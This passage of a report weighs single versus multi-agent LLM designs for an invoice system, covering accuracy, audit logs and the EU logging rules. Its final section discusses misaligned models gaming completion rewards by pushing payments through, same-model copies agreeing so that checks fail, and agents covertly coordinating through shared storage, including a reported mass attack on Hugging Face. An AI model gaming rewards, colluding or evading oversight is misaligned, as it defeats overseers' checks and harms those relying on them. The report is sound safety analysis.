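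The gains over voting (1.3 and 2.7 points) are smaller than the uncertainty in each score (about 3 points either way). Wunderlich and colleagues also chose the best settings for each method on the same questions they used to compare them, which favors debate and mixture-of-agents because they have more settings to adjust. They argue that the pattern is reliable because it recurred with similar settings and on a second test. Unlike many newer models, theirs was not trained to reason at length before answering, so the extra rounds may have supplied reasoning that a newer model would do by itself.

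Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, on 250 questions from the same test, produced a different result. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, debate was right 56.7% of the time and a vote among 16 attempts was right 58.1% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. The vote also used fewer tokens. Mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below what voting would achieve with the same number of tokens (95% interval 2.8 to 11.8). Whether discussion beats voting may therefore depend on the model.

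Debate can also make a wrong answer look more trustworthy. In this experiment, the debating agents all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, while five independent attempts all gave the same wrong answer for only 2.4%. A policy gate that accepted agreement among agents as proof that a payment was correct would be far less safe after a debate than before one.

A simple model explains why discussion can lower accuracy. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the agents are right to begin with, one round changes accuracy by

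(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*

Discussion lowers accuracy when *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*). For example, if discussion corrects 20% of wrong agents and misleads 5% of right ones, it helps only when fewer than 80% start out right. If agents got 96% of invoices right before discussion, one round would lower that to 92%.

Discussion between agents can introduce many more errors than it corrects. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tracked answers to 371 school-level mathematics problems in ChatEval, a system in which agents with different roles discuss an answer. Between the first agent's answer and the final one, 36 answers changed from right to wrong and six from wrong to right.

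### When messages add information

Agents can tell one another something new only if they have different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves this with information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *X* the evidence that every agent receives, *X*₁ to *X*ₖ the evidence that only one agent receives, and *H* the record of all their messages. The expression I(*A*; *B* | *C*) stands for how much *B* reveals about *A* to someone who already knows *C*. The result is that

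if I(*Y*; *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ | *X*) = 0, then I(*Y*; *H* | *X*) = 0

The agents' messages depend only on what the agents have read and on chance, so the messages can't provide information about the answer if the agents' private evidence doesn't. For example, if three agents have all read the same invoice and purchase order, their discussion will add no facts about the payment beyond those in the two documents, however long it lasts.

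The result applies to an ideal reader that draws every possible conclusion from the evidence. Real models overlook things, so discussion may still be useful. A message such as "check the delivery charge" would give the ideal reader no new information, but it may lead another agent to find a mistake. A single agent might also find the mistake by thinking longer or trying again, so only an experiment can show which is the better use of the tokens.

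Tran and Kiela make a related argument for single agents. If a team's final agent sees only messages that others wrote from the full evidence, its lowest possible error rate is no lower than that of an agent that reads all the evidence. The argument again assumes a perfect reader, so they also tested text that was harder to read. The single agent did better than the sequential team when they replaced 30% of the text with random tokens, but the team was clearly ahead when they replaced 70%. When they only added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead. Dividing the work seems to help more with badly corrupted text than with padded text.

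Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's condition does not hold when a retrieval agent has its own sources. If only that agent can open the purchase order, its message that the company ordered 40 chairs at $110 each gives the other agents information they could not have worked out from the invoice. The theorem also assumes that no new information arrives from outside during the discussion, which is false once an agent searches a database.

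Separate pieces of evidence may be useful only in combination. Suppose three agents each see one coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Any one or two of the results give no information about the answer, but all three determine it. An agent therefore cannot always judge which of its facts are worth passing on.

When the condition doesn't hold, the agents have something to tell one another, but they won't necessarily do better than one agent with access to everything. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with 200 questions on which each of five agents saw only part of the evidence. The evidence they all shared favored a wrong answer, and their private evidence together pointed to the right one. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

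| Set-up | Correct | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Five agents with partial evidence, voting | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Thirty attempts with partial evidence, voting | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Five agents with partial evidence, debating | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| The same debate, with messages from unrelated questions | 24.8% | 34,819 |

Debate did better than voting, because agents that had all seen the same misleading evidence mostly made the same mistake when they voted. But debate did worse than guessing or a debate in which the messages were about something else. One agent that could read everything was right five times as often as the debating agents and used about 3% as many tokens. All five agents mentioned all their private evidence on only 6% of questions.

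These results come from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and artificial questions. A stronger model would probably pass on more of the information it had. But in a smaller trial with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, agents with partial evidence answered none of 50 questions correctly, while a single agent with all the evidence answered all 50 correctly.

The invoice and the purchase order are short enough for one agent to read together, so accuracy alone is a poor reason to split them between agents. A separate retrieval agent makes more sense when there is too much material for one agent to read well, or when the agent that takes actions should not see text from outsiders.

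Sajjadi Mohammadabadi identifies two other conditions under which communication could help: the agents' models make different mistakes, as in the panels of validators discussed earlier, or an outside check accepts good changes and rejects bad ones, such as by running a program to see whether it works. In a test on 80 programming problems with divided evidence and such a check, real messages raised accuracy by 8.7 points over irrelevant ones, but the uncertainty interval ran from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 18.8. In a fair comparison, the single agent would also have that check. For the invoice system, both designs should be able to run the code that compares the invoice with the purchase order.

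### Teams with specialized roles

Fu and colleagues compared a single agent with six multi-agent systems. All seven used GPT-4.1, the same tools, the same scoring and the same step limits for each run of the underlying agent. The researchers measured token use but did not equalize it. The single agent could call on a search helper, so it was not strictly alone. The table gives the average over three runs on 3,302 tasks in mathematics, reading, programming and other subjects.

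| System | How it works | Accuracy | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent controls the whole task | 76.7% | 23,713 |
| EvoAgent | Evolves the agents' prompts | 79.7% | 30,037 |
| ChatEval | Agents with different roles discuss answers | 74.9% | 103,023 |
| LLM-Debate | Agents debate their answers | 74.7% | 32,987 |
| Jarvis | A controller plans the task and assigns executors | 69.3% | 8,654 |
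| CAMEL | Agents with set roles follow rules for communicating | 68.6% | 7,725 |
| AutoGen | Agents work through a conversation | 67.9% | 11,635 |

Only EvoAgent beat the single agent overall, and it did so in all three runs. About two thirds of its net gain came from one set of reasoning problems, on which it scored 94.6%, compared with the single agent's 78.3%. The systems' performance also varied widely by task. ChatEval beat the single agent by 22 points at following detailed instructions but solved only 4.4% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 48.9% for the single agent.

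Jarvis is the most similar to the invoice system because its controller divides the task and assigns the parts to executors. It scored 7.3 points below the single agent on the broad set of tasks, most of which gave the agents few tools and little to look up. On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require searching the web, reading files and using tools, Jarvis solved 46.7% of the tasks, compared with 37.6% for the single agent, and used 28% fewer tokens. EvoAgent, which came first on the broad set, scored slightly below the single agent on GAIA and used more than three times as many tokens.

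The GAIA result is the best sign in this study that dividing work by role can be both cheaper and more accurate. But it comes from one run, in which Jarvis solved 15 more tasks than the single agent. That lead came entirely from the easier levels, as each system solved five of the 26 hardest tasks.

*Clinical Agents* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system closer to a team with separate retrieval and validation. The system works through medical cases in five stages, from choosing a hospital department to planning treatment. An orchestrator calls on specialized agents, retrieves medical guidelines and similar past cases, and checks whether important evidence is missing. If so, it returns to an earlier stage to look for that evidence.

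This specialized team was compared with single agents and other teams on 2,023 cases, with GPT-5.2 as the model for all of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the stages, the specialized team scored 0.511, the best single agent 0.470, and GPT-5.2 without tools or added structure 0.452. The largest improvement over the best single agent was in choosing medical tests, where the score rose from 0.396 to 0.482. The score for diagnosis rose only from 0.582 to 0.598.

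Choosing tests improved most, which makes sense because a search for missing evidence should reveal which tests a doctor still needs. Ge and colleagues also report that when the system's first diagnosis was wrong, it went back for more evidence in 83% of cases and recovered the correct diagnosis in 64%. Another model scored the diagnoses on a five-point scale, but when two clinicians rated a sample, their scores were within one point of the model's in at least 88% of cases.

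The main comparison held the model constant but not the number of calls, and the orchestrator makes extra calls to try out possible next steps before choosing one. The system also combined several features that a single agent could have, including the guidelines, the library of past cases and the option to go back. The gain is therefore good evidence for the whole design, but it doesn't show how much came from dividing the work among separate agents.

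Telling agents to play different roles appears to add little on its own. Tran and Kiela's team of agents, which included a fact extractor and a skeptic, did no better than a single agent once both had enough tokens to reason. Pitre and colleagues detected no effect from explicit roles in their debates. Besides changing the prompts, Jarvis and the medical system divided the task and let agents fetch new material.

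To test the invoice system directly, a company could give one agent the invoice, the purchase order, the supplier's record and the same policy gate as the team. The agent would then attempt each invoice several times, until it had used as many tokens as the team. If the team still made fewer mistakes, neither better information nor more tokens would explain the difference.

### How to spend a larger budget

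Switching to a better model can improve accuracy more than adding agents, and with less computing time. In Wunderlich and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B never reached 53% accuracy, however many attempts or agents they gave it. A single answer from the 70B version was correct 64.3% of the time and took less computing time than the largest teams of small models. Switching is only possible if a better model is available, and the best one may already be in use.

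If a company mixes strong and weak models, the agents that do the work seem to need the strong one more than the agent that combines the results. In mixture-of-agents, strong workers with a weak final agent scored 69.6%, compared with 52.9% for weak workers with a strong final agent. On web questions, Kim and colleagues found that a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat the reverse by 2 to 5 points in all three model families they tried. These tests measured accuracy on questions, and a weak orchestrator could be a poor way to save money in a system where it decides what reaches the executor.

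A system can also reserve extra tokens for the cases most likely to benefit. Wunderlich and colleagues found that using 15 to 20 times the computing time raised accuracy by 9.0 points on hard questions but only 2.2 points on easy ones. The invoice system could use one agent for routine invoices and bring in others when the totals disagree or a document is missing.

Each additional correct answer can take far more tokens than the average correct answer. In Fu and colleagues' results, the single agent used about 31,000 tokens per correct answer. EvoAgent used 6,324 more tokens per task than the single agent and got an additional 3.05% of the tasks right, which works out to about 207,000 tokens for each additional correct answer. Jarvis used only about 12,500 tokens per correct answer, which could make it the best choice for work where mistakes are easy to find and fix.

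For the invoice system, the company can do the same calculation in dollars. Suppose a team of agents costs 10 cents more per invoice than a single agent and reduces wrong payments from 40 to 30 in every 1,000. For every 1,000 invoices, the company pays an extra $100 to avoid 10 mistakes, or $10 each. That is worth paying if a wrong payment usually means losing thousands of dollars to a fraudster, but not if an employee can correct most of them with a two-minute phone call.

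## Whether records from separate agents make audits easier

A company might prefer a team of agents to a single agent if the team's mistakes are easier to trace, even if the team pays just as many wrong invoices. How easy the mistakes are to trace depends on what the system records besides the agents' messages, and on whether the auditor can trust those records.

### What an auditor needs to know

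After a wrong payment, an auditor has five questions.

| Question | What would answer it in the invoice system |
|---|---|
| What happened? | The payment service's receipt, with the amount, account and time |
| Which component caused it? | Linked records that lead from the receipt back to the clerk's request |
| What had that component seen? | The exact text it received, and where the text came from |
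| Whose authority did it use? | The clerk's request, the company's rules and any approvals |
| Is the record complete? | A comparison with an independent source, such as the bank statement |

An auditor can use the bank statement to find a payment that is missing from the log, but not to find a missing message between two agents. The log itself has to show when a message is missing.

### One wrong payment in two logs

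Suppose the chair supplier bills $4,800 instead of $4,400 and sends an email claiming that both sides agreed to a new price. Nobody at the company did. The policy gate checks only that a payment has a purchase order number and goes to the account on file. If one agent did all the work, the log might look like this:

| Step | Component | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clerk | Asks the agent to settle the invoice |
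| 2 | Agent | Opens the invoice, for $4,800 |
| 3 | Agent | Opens the purchase order, for $4,400 |
| 4 | Agent | Opens the supplier's email about the new price |
| 5 | Agent | Requests a payment of $4,800, "the approved price" |
| 6 | Policy gate | Allows the payment |
| 7 | Payment service | Pays $4,800 |

With separate roles, it might look like this:

| Step | Component | Record |
|---|---|---|
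| 1 | Clerk | Asks the orchestrator to settle the invoice |
| 2 | Retrieval agent | Opens the invoice and the email, and reports $4,800 and "an email says the new price was agreed" |
| 3 | Orchestrator | Passes on $4,800 and "the new price was agreed" |
| 4 | Recommendation agent | Proposes $4,800, "the approved price" |
| 5 | Validation agent | Opens the purchase order, for $4,400, and approves $4,800 because of "the approved price" |
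| 6 | Policy gate | Allows the payment |
| 7 | Executor | Pays $4,800 |

The auditor can see from the team's log where the supplier's claim became an approved price, and that the validation agent never received the email. The single agent made the same change somewhere between opening the email and requesting the payment, but its log has no record of it.

An auditor cannot tell from the team's log which agent was at fault. The orchestrator dropped the source, but the validation agent, whose job was to check claims, accepted one it could not check. Neither log shows whether someone in the purchasing department agreed to the price by phone.

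The company could get some of the same benefit from a single agent. If the payment form required a source for every reason, the agent might have written "approved price, according to the supplier's email". The single agent's log is also one sequence, whereas the auditor has to assemble the team's log from several components.

### Linking the records

To put the team's log together, the auditor needs each record to have its own identifier and to list the identifiers of the records it drew on. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose a common format for this. The software around the model writes a record whenever information moves between an agent and its tools, its memory or another agent. The validation agent's approval might produce the following record:

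| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Position | Payment run 812, record 5, with the time and a link to the previous record |
| Component and authority | Validation agent, acting on the clerk's request in record 1 |
| Inputs | The proposal in record 4, labeled as relying on an outside email, and the purchase order, labeled as a company record |
| Output | Approval of $4,800 to the account on file |
| Checks | The amount does not match the purchase order |

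The auditor follows the inputs backward from the approval to the email. If the labels stay attached through every rewrite, the policy gate can also use them to block the payment, much as CaMeL's interpreter uses its tags.

Ordinary code has to write the agents' records, because a model may misreport what it read. The code should also label each result with its source when a tool returns it, without relying on any statement in the text about where it came from. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which one planted line made a simple source check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

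Labeling is harder when an agent summarizes company records and outside emails together. Labeling the whole summary as outside text is safe, but the gate may then block almost everything. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarizing the two kinds of text separately or tracking the source of each claim.

The records are small and quick to produce. They averaged 524 bytes in Shah and Kathrotia's tests, and most kinds took a median of 12 to 22 microseconds. A thousand of them would take up about half a megabyte, though archived screenshots could add gigabytes. Privacy may be a bigger problem than storage, since a complete log can contain personal data and details of credentials. Surapani and colleagues warn that this makes the log a valuable target.

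### Altered and missing records

An agent that can edit its own log can hide a mistake, and so can an attacker who controls the agent. Append-only storage accepts new records but does not allow changes or deletions. The agents should have no direct access to it.

A hash chain makes tampering detectable. The software stores each record *r*ᵢ with a hash *h*ᵢ, which it calculates from the record and the previous hash:

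*h*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

H is the hash function. If someone later changes $4,800 to $4,400 in one record, that record no longer matches its hash. Someone who can rewrite the entire log could recalculate all the hashes, and Shah and Kathrotia's design does not protect against this. The company could regularly send the latest hash to an outside auditor, who would notice if earlier records changed.

A hash chain can't reveal an event that no component recorded. Attackers may steer an agent toward a route that the software doesn't log, or flood the log with events. Shah and Kathrotia leave both problems open.

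Records can also disappear without an attack. Jing recorded every stage of every action when the actions ran one at a time. But when several programs wrote to the log at once, it lost 9.66% of records with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. The software that read the log also skipped damaged lines without warning, so nobody would have known records were missing.

The chair payment produced seven records. If the system lost each one independently at the two-writer rate, the log would be complete about half the time, and at the eight-writer rate, about 7% of the time. The system would lose fewer records if its components seldom wrote at the same time, but a team of agents has more chances to do so than a single agent processing invoices one by one.

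Jing fixed the problem with a lock that lets only one program write at a time. No records went missing in repeated tests with up to eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Numbering each component's records in order would also help, because a missing number would show that a record was lost.

### Valid credentials and a missing person

A complete log may still not show who was responsible. Suppose the executor makes all the company's payments through one shared account, and the orchestrator gives each task a new number without storing the clerk's name. Every component presents a valid credential and every check passes, but the auditor can trace the $4,800 payment only to the orchestrator, not to the clerk who requested it.

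Surapani and colleagues call this the attribution gap. They consider such a call more dangerous than one without a credential, because it looks legitimate. The simplest remedy is to pass the clerk's request ID with every message and store it with the payment.

Signatures make the chain of delegation harder to forge. In one protocol that Surapani and colleagues describe, the system records a person's authorization at the start of a session, and each agent adds a signed entry when it delegates work. An auditor can then check the chain without contacting the agents.

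The signatures prove that each key holder passed on authority, but not that the clerk wanted the result. The clerk asked the system to settle an invoice, and models turned that request into a payment $400 above the purchase order. Surapani and colleagues conclude that more cryptography cannot prove that the clerk wanted this payment. To establish that, the clerk would have to approve the specific payment, or the company would have to show that the payment necessarily fell within the original request.

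Industry surveys suggest that many companies have trouble tracing what their agents do. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions "to a human or system" in all environments, 46% could in some and 9% could in none, while 16% were unsure (*The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents*, 2026). Surapani and colleagues cite the 28% figure but describe it as tracing to a human sponsor, which is a stricter standard. Most respondents reported at least partial tracing, so the survey doesn't support Surapani and colleagues' suggestion that accountability may be absent from about three quarters of deployments.

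Strata Identity, which sells software for managing agents' identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The 285 respondents described their own organizations in September and October 2025, and the published results include no test of their answers.

A later survey, reported in Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026), suggests one reason for the difficulty. It found that 43% of organizations used shared or generic accounts for agents, and 31% said agents sometimes worked under a person's identity. Aembit, another identity company, sponsored the survey. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports the survey's best-known result, that 68% of organizations cannot clearly tell agents from humans. However, Security Point Break's wording is that they cannot "very clearly" tell the two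 apart, so the 68% could include organizations that can do so fairly well.

### How often investigators find the fault

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can find the cause of a failure by reading the log. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labeled the agent and step responsible for each failure. The labeling took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

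Models were best at naming the agent when they read the whole log at once. They were right 53.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for random guessing, but they found the right step only 8.7% of the time. Reading one step at a time was the best method for finding the step, but its accuracy of 14.2% was barely better than the roughly 12% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell as logs got longer, and was close to zero for finding the step in logs of 93 to 130 steps.

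The models did better at finding patterns across many failures. All three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in one well-known system. A company could use such a method to decide which agent to improve, even if it could not trust the result for a single payment.

Most of these results came from GPT-4o. The logs contained what the agents wrote but often not what they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers could not reliably explain at least 21% of the Who&When failures from such logs. The researchers collected 220 new failures, along with the agents' inputs, outputs, tool results and settings.

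In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 216 failures they created by planting faults. They compared full records with standard telemetry, the data that monitoring software collects about which component ran, in what order and whether it succeeded. Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 120 runs and used code to trace each one backward through the records.

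| Study | Kind of failure | Records available | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Natural | Mostly agents' outputs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Natural | Agents' outputs | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues | Natural | Full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Zhu and Pu | Planted | Standard telemetry | 10–11% | 0.5% or less |
| Zhu and Pu | Planted | Full records | 45–98% | 34–97% |
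| Shah and Kathrotia | Planted | Tool calls only | Not reported | 16.7% |
| Shah and Kathrotia | Planted | Full transfer records | Not reported | 98.3% |

Fuller records helped in every study that compared them with sparser ones. With standard telemetry, the models Zhu and Pu tested could almost always detect that a run had failed, but not where the failure began. When they removed only the record of what each component had chosen, no model found the origin of any failure. A log that lists the invoice system's components and marks every step "completed" would have the same weakness.

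The highest scores come from planted faults, which are easier to trace because researchers know which records will expose them. When Zhu and Pu gave the same five models 218 of Chen and colleagues' natural failures, the models found the right step only 9.6% to 24.3% of the time. Zhu and Pu had shortened long inputs, which may explain part of the drop. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the record format and the faults, so they measured their 98.3% under ideal conditions.

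These comparisons vary the records but not the number of agents. The best available evidence on dividing work among agents comes from Chen and colleagues, whose three systems include a single coding agent with distinct parts for planning and using tools. With full records, the investigator found the right part of that agent in 63.6% of failures and the right step in 29.6%, compared with about 67% and 31% for the two multi-agent systems. The single agent had only 44 failures and a different kind of task, so the comparison could have missed a moderate advantage for either design. But the results show no sign that dividing the work makes faults much easier to find.

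Newer methods are better at tracing failures to their source, but they still often miss it. *BLADE* (2026) averaged 57.6% for identifying the step that caused a failure and 66.8% for identifying the agent responsible, across five sets of natural and planted failures. The strongest competing methods averaged 52.0% and 64.0%. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), every method tested was much worse at identifying the step than at identifying the agent.

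Some of the disagreement is about what counts as causing a failure. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the chair payment, that is probably the orchestrator's message, since the validation agent might have objected if the message had included the fact that the price came from an email. Chen and colleagues blame a later checker if its job was to catch the mistake, so they would blame the validation agent. Both answers are reasonable, and *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that some recent work accepts several defensible answers for one failure.

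A model that investigates failures also needs to recognize when the evidence is insufficient. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log can become "a precise record attached to the wrong explanation". Zhu and Pu created pairs of failures that began in different places but left identical records, and told the models not to name an origin if the records could not settle it. When those records were detailed, Claude Opus 5 still named one in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max every time. Telling the models to rule out other explanations first reduced the rate for Claude and the two GPT models but did not change it for DeepSeek or Qwen.

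### What messages leave out

The validation agent wrote that it approved $4,800 because of "the approved price", but that may not be the real reason. It might have ignored the purchase order, or tended to accept any proposal with a confident reason, and then written a plausible explanation. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor", that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

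Separate records make it easier to tell what an agent could have known. If the agents have separate contexts and the log contains every input, an auditor who doesn't find an email among the validation agent's inputs can be sure that the agent did not read it during that run. A single agent that has opened a dozen documents could have relied on any of them.

The auditor can also test an explanation by rerunning part of the task. For example, they could restore "an email says" to the orchestrator's message and run the later steps 20 times with a dummy payment tool, then do the same with the original message. If the validation agent rejects the payment much more often with the restored words, the omission probably mattered. When Chen and colleagues let an investigator rerun failed tasks in this way, its accuracy at finding the step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. The test requires saved inputs and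 the same version of the model, and the company may have neither if it waits too long.

### The EU's logging rules

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how they operated (Article 12), and will require providers to keep these logs (Article 19). Surapani and colleagues point out that writers on agent security often confuse Article 12 with Article 13, which covers the information that providers must give to organizations using their systems. Article 14 requires human oversight.

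The logging duties do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU diplomatic service's page *Artificial Intelligence* lists the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products. The Council of the EU lists the same postponement in its timeline of the law. According to the law firm Cooley, the amending regulation came into force on July 27, 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the new dates cover sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 12 and 19.

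The listed fields include employment, education and access to essential services, so the invoice system would probably not be high-risk, but a system that ranks job applicants probably would be. Even in a listed field, the Act exempts some systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks without materially influencing a decision, but it never exempts systems that profile people.

Surapani and colleagues note that the Act requires outcomes such as traceability rather than a particular design, so separate agents are not mandatory. A single agent with complete records could comply, and a team of agents might not if it loses records or the link to the responsible person.

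## Narrow agents as a safeguard against misaligned models

In the earlier examples, wrong payments came from mistakes or outsiders. They could also come from a misaligned model, meaning one that consistently works toward results its developers did not intend. Suppose the model behind the invoice system was rewarded in training whenever a task ended as "complete". It might push invoices through whether or not they are correct, and leave out facts that would delay them. Good logs would record those payments but wouldn't stop them.

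Some writers on AI safety proposed dividing advanced AI into narrow parts to guard against misaligned models. Their argument depends on the parts being independent, which separate permissions do not guarantee.

### The original case

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described advanced AI as a collection of systems that each provide a bounded service, such as translating a text. Drexler called this model Comprehensive AI Services and offered it as an alternative to the common picture of a single agent that improves itself and acts on its own goals. Together, the services could do whatever a general agent could, including developing new services. An engineering system, for example, could use one component to discuss the user's wishes, another to turn them into specifications, and others to generate designs and score them. No component would have the job of improving itself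 or changing the wider world, and developers could test each one separately.

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) adapts the idea to language models. Several models propose plans, other models criticize them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and monitoring. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler has people choose between the plans. A powerful model can fill any of the roles, because safety is supposed to come from the relationships between roles rather than from weak components.

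The research organization Ought reached a similar design by asking how developers should train AI. Its paper *The spectrum* (2022) distinguishes two ways to supervise a system. Developers can supervise outcomes, by adjusting the system until its results score well, or supervise process, by checking that each step is a sound way to do its part of the task. To find out whether iron supplements help someone, a system could search for studies, discard those that are not randomized or have a high risk of bias, and summarize the rest. A person can check each of these steps today, while the effects of the supplements might take years to appear. Ought also argues that a capable system will eventually find ways to raise its outcome score without doing what people want.

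Some experimental evidence supports process supervision. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI found that a model trained to grade each step of a solution was much more reliable than one trained on final answers. OpenAI did not know whether the result would hold outside mathematics. The steps came from one model's reasoning, so the result supports checking intermediate work but not dividing it among agents.

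### Four premises

The combined argument has four premises:

1. Each agent has a bounded task, with limits on time and money, so it does not need an open-ended goal.
2. The agents produce intermediate results that people or other agents can inspect.
3. Proposals and criticisms come from sources independent enough that at least one would expose a harmful plan.
4. The agent that makes a plan has no authority to carry it out.

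The last premise is the most secure, because permissions work the same way regardless of a model's goals. A recommendation agent without tools cannot make a payment, though it can still try to persuade components that can.

Limiting a model's task is a less secure safeguard. Drexler's *Role Architectures* (2023) argues that making a model behave acceptably in one role, with set inputs and actions, is much easier than making it behave well everywhere. That is plausible, but limiting the role does not change the model's tendencies. A model that tends to push payments through still has that tendency when its only task is to compare two amounts.

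Inspecting the messages between agents has become more valuable as models solve more problems without visible reasoning, because agents still have to write down what they pass to one another. Drexler notes that other components must be able to interpret a plan to carry it out, and suggests rejecting plans that come with poor explanations. But a plan can be clear without showing why the agent chose it. For example, a proposal to buy chairs at a fair price from one of two suppliers looks the same whether the agent compared quality or always favors that supplier. An auditor might notice the bias only after comparing hundreds of proposals.

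The premise about independent sources is the least secure, and most of the recent evidence concerns it.

### When copies agree without talking

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) points out that the agents in a system often run on the same model, with separate contexts and no shared memory. Such agents may make matching choices without communicating. In one example, two players who choose at random, in the proportions that game theory recommends, earn an average of 1.2 each. If two agents independently pick the same option, one earns 3 and the other earns 2.

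Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, measured this kind of agreement on 100 maps, with five trials on each. Agents running on the same model ranked the places they wanted to go and exchanged their rankings. When two wanted the same place, each separately named the agent that should have it. With five of the seven models, the agents agreed at the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts, and with the best model they agreed in 99.0%.

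These agents shared habits and an assigned goal, so the experiment is not evidence that copies of a model share a hidden aim. But a shared habit could be enough to make a check fail, even if neither agent knows what the other is doing. For example, if the model tends to treat payment as success, the recommendation agent may leave out a doubt about the invoice and the validation agent may not ask about it.

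In a log, this would look much like the correlated mistakes discussed earlier. The direction of the errors would be a clue. Ordinary mistakes should include correct invoices that the agents rejected as well as wrong ones they approved, while a tendency to get invoices paid would produce mostly wrong approvals. However, a badly written prompt could have the same effect.

Copies do not always agree, even when agreement would benefit them. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which one player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and the other, Bob, has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light as a signal without losing points, but the players have not agreed what it means. Her best choice is therefore to give up 5 points to remove a wall and show Bob the animal, which guarantees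 a net gain of 5.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat", so it did well when paired with a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 took the light to mean "dog", so the two models failed when paired with each other. Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2, which had removed the wall in about 75% of cases, now removed it in only about 5% and switched on the light whichever animal it saw. The light therefore carried no information, but GPT-5.2 acted as if its copy would understand it.

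### Cooperation between independently built agents

The failure between Gemini and GPT suggests that using different models makes collusion harder, but that protection may not last. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had newer models write programs for cooperative games. Each model could test its program only against itself. The researchers then paired programs that the same model had written in separate sessions, with no contact between them.

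In one kitchen game, partners had to work out a convention while they played. Programs from a standard training method scored an average of 145 with themselves and −81 with independently trained partners. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 and 172, respectively. Chirra and colleagues report that programs by models from different families also worked well together. Unlike the models Hayler and colleagues studied, these models could revise their programs after testing them, so better models probably don't fully explain the difference in results.

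Longer and less structured tasks have been harder. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), the top model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 17.5% for coordination at the hardest level. GPT-5.4 ranked second on the benchmark's basic measure, with 11.8% at that level, but scored only 4.2% for coordination. Newer models may do better.

In all these experiments, researchers asked agents to cooperate on a legitimate task. The experiments measure an ability that collusion would require, but not how inclined models are to use it against the people in charge.

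### Channels nobody meant to create

Agents can also find each other through shared storage. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a place to store notes. The prompts didn't mention other agents. Two of the problems were halves of one calculation. In one run, the two agents with these problems could work out their own halves, 34 and 39, but each had to report the product, 1,326. Each saved its half, checked the store again, found the other's number and submitted the right answer.

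With GPT-6 Astra, both agents in the pair gave the correct answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment. They never succeeded when each agent had a private store that looked the same. After the researchers removed the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting" from the prompt, agents read one another's entries in one of 50 runs, down from all 50.

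The agents were doing their assigned work and may not have realized that anyone else had written the notes. But the experiment shows how easily information can pass between separate contexts. Abrahamsson and colleagues also describe a real case, citing an investigation by the AI evaluation organization METR. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI test environments that were supposed to be isolated from one another used a shared software cache as a message board. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board in one week, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

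The incident provides much stronger evidence than the games do that agents can organize in ways their operators never planned. It involved far more agents than an invoice system has, but two agents would need only one shared folder to coordinate.

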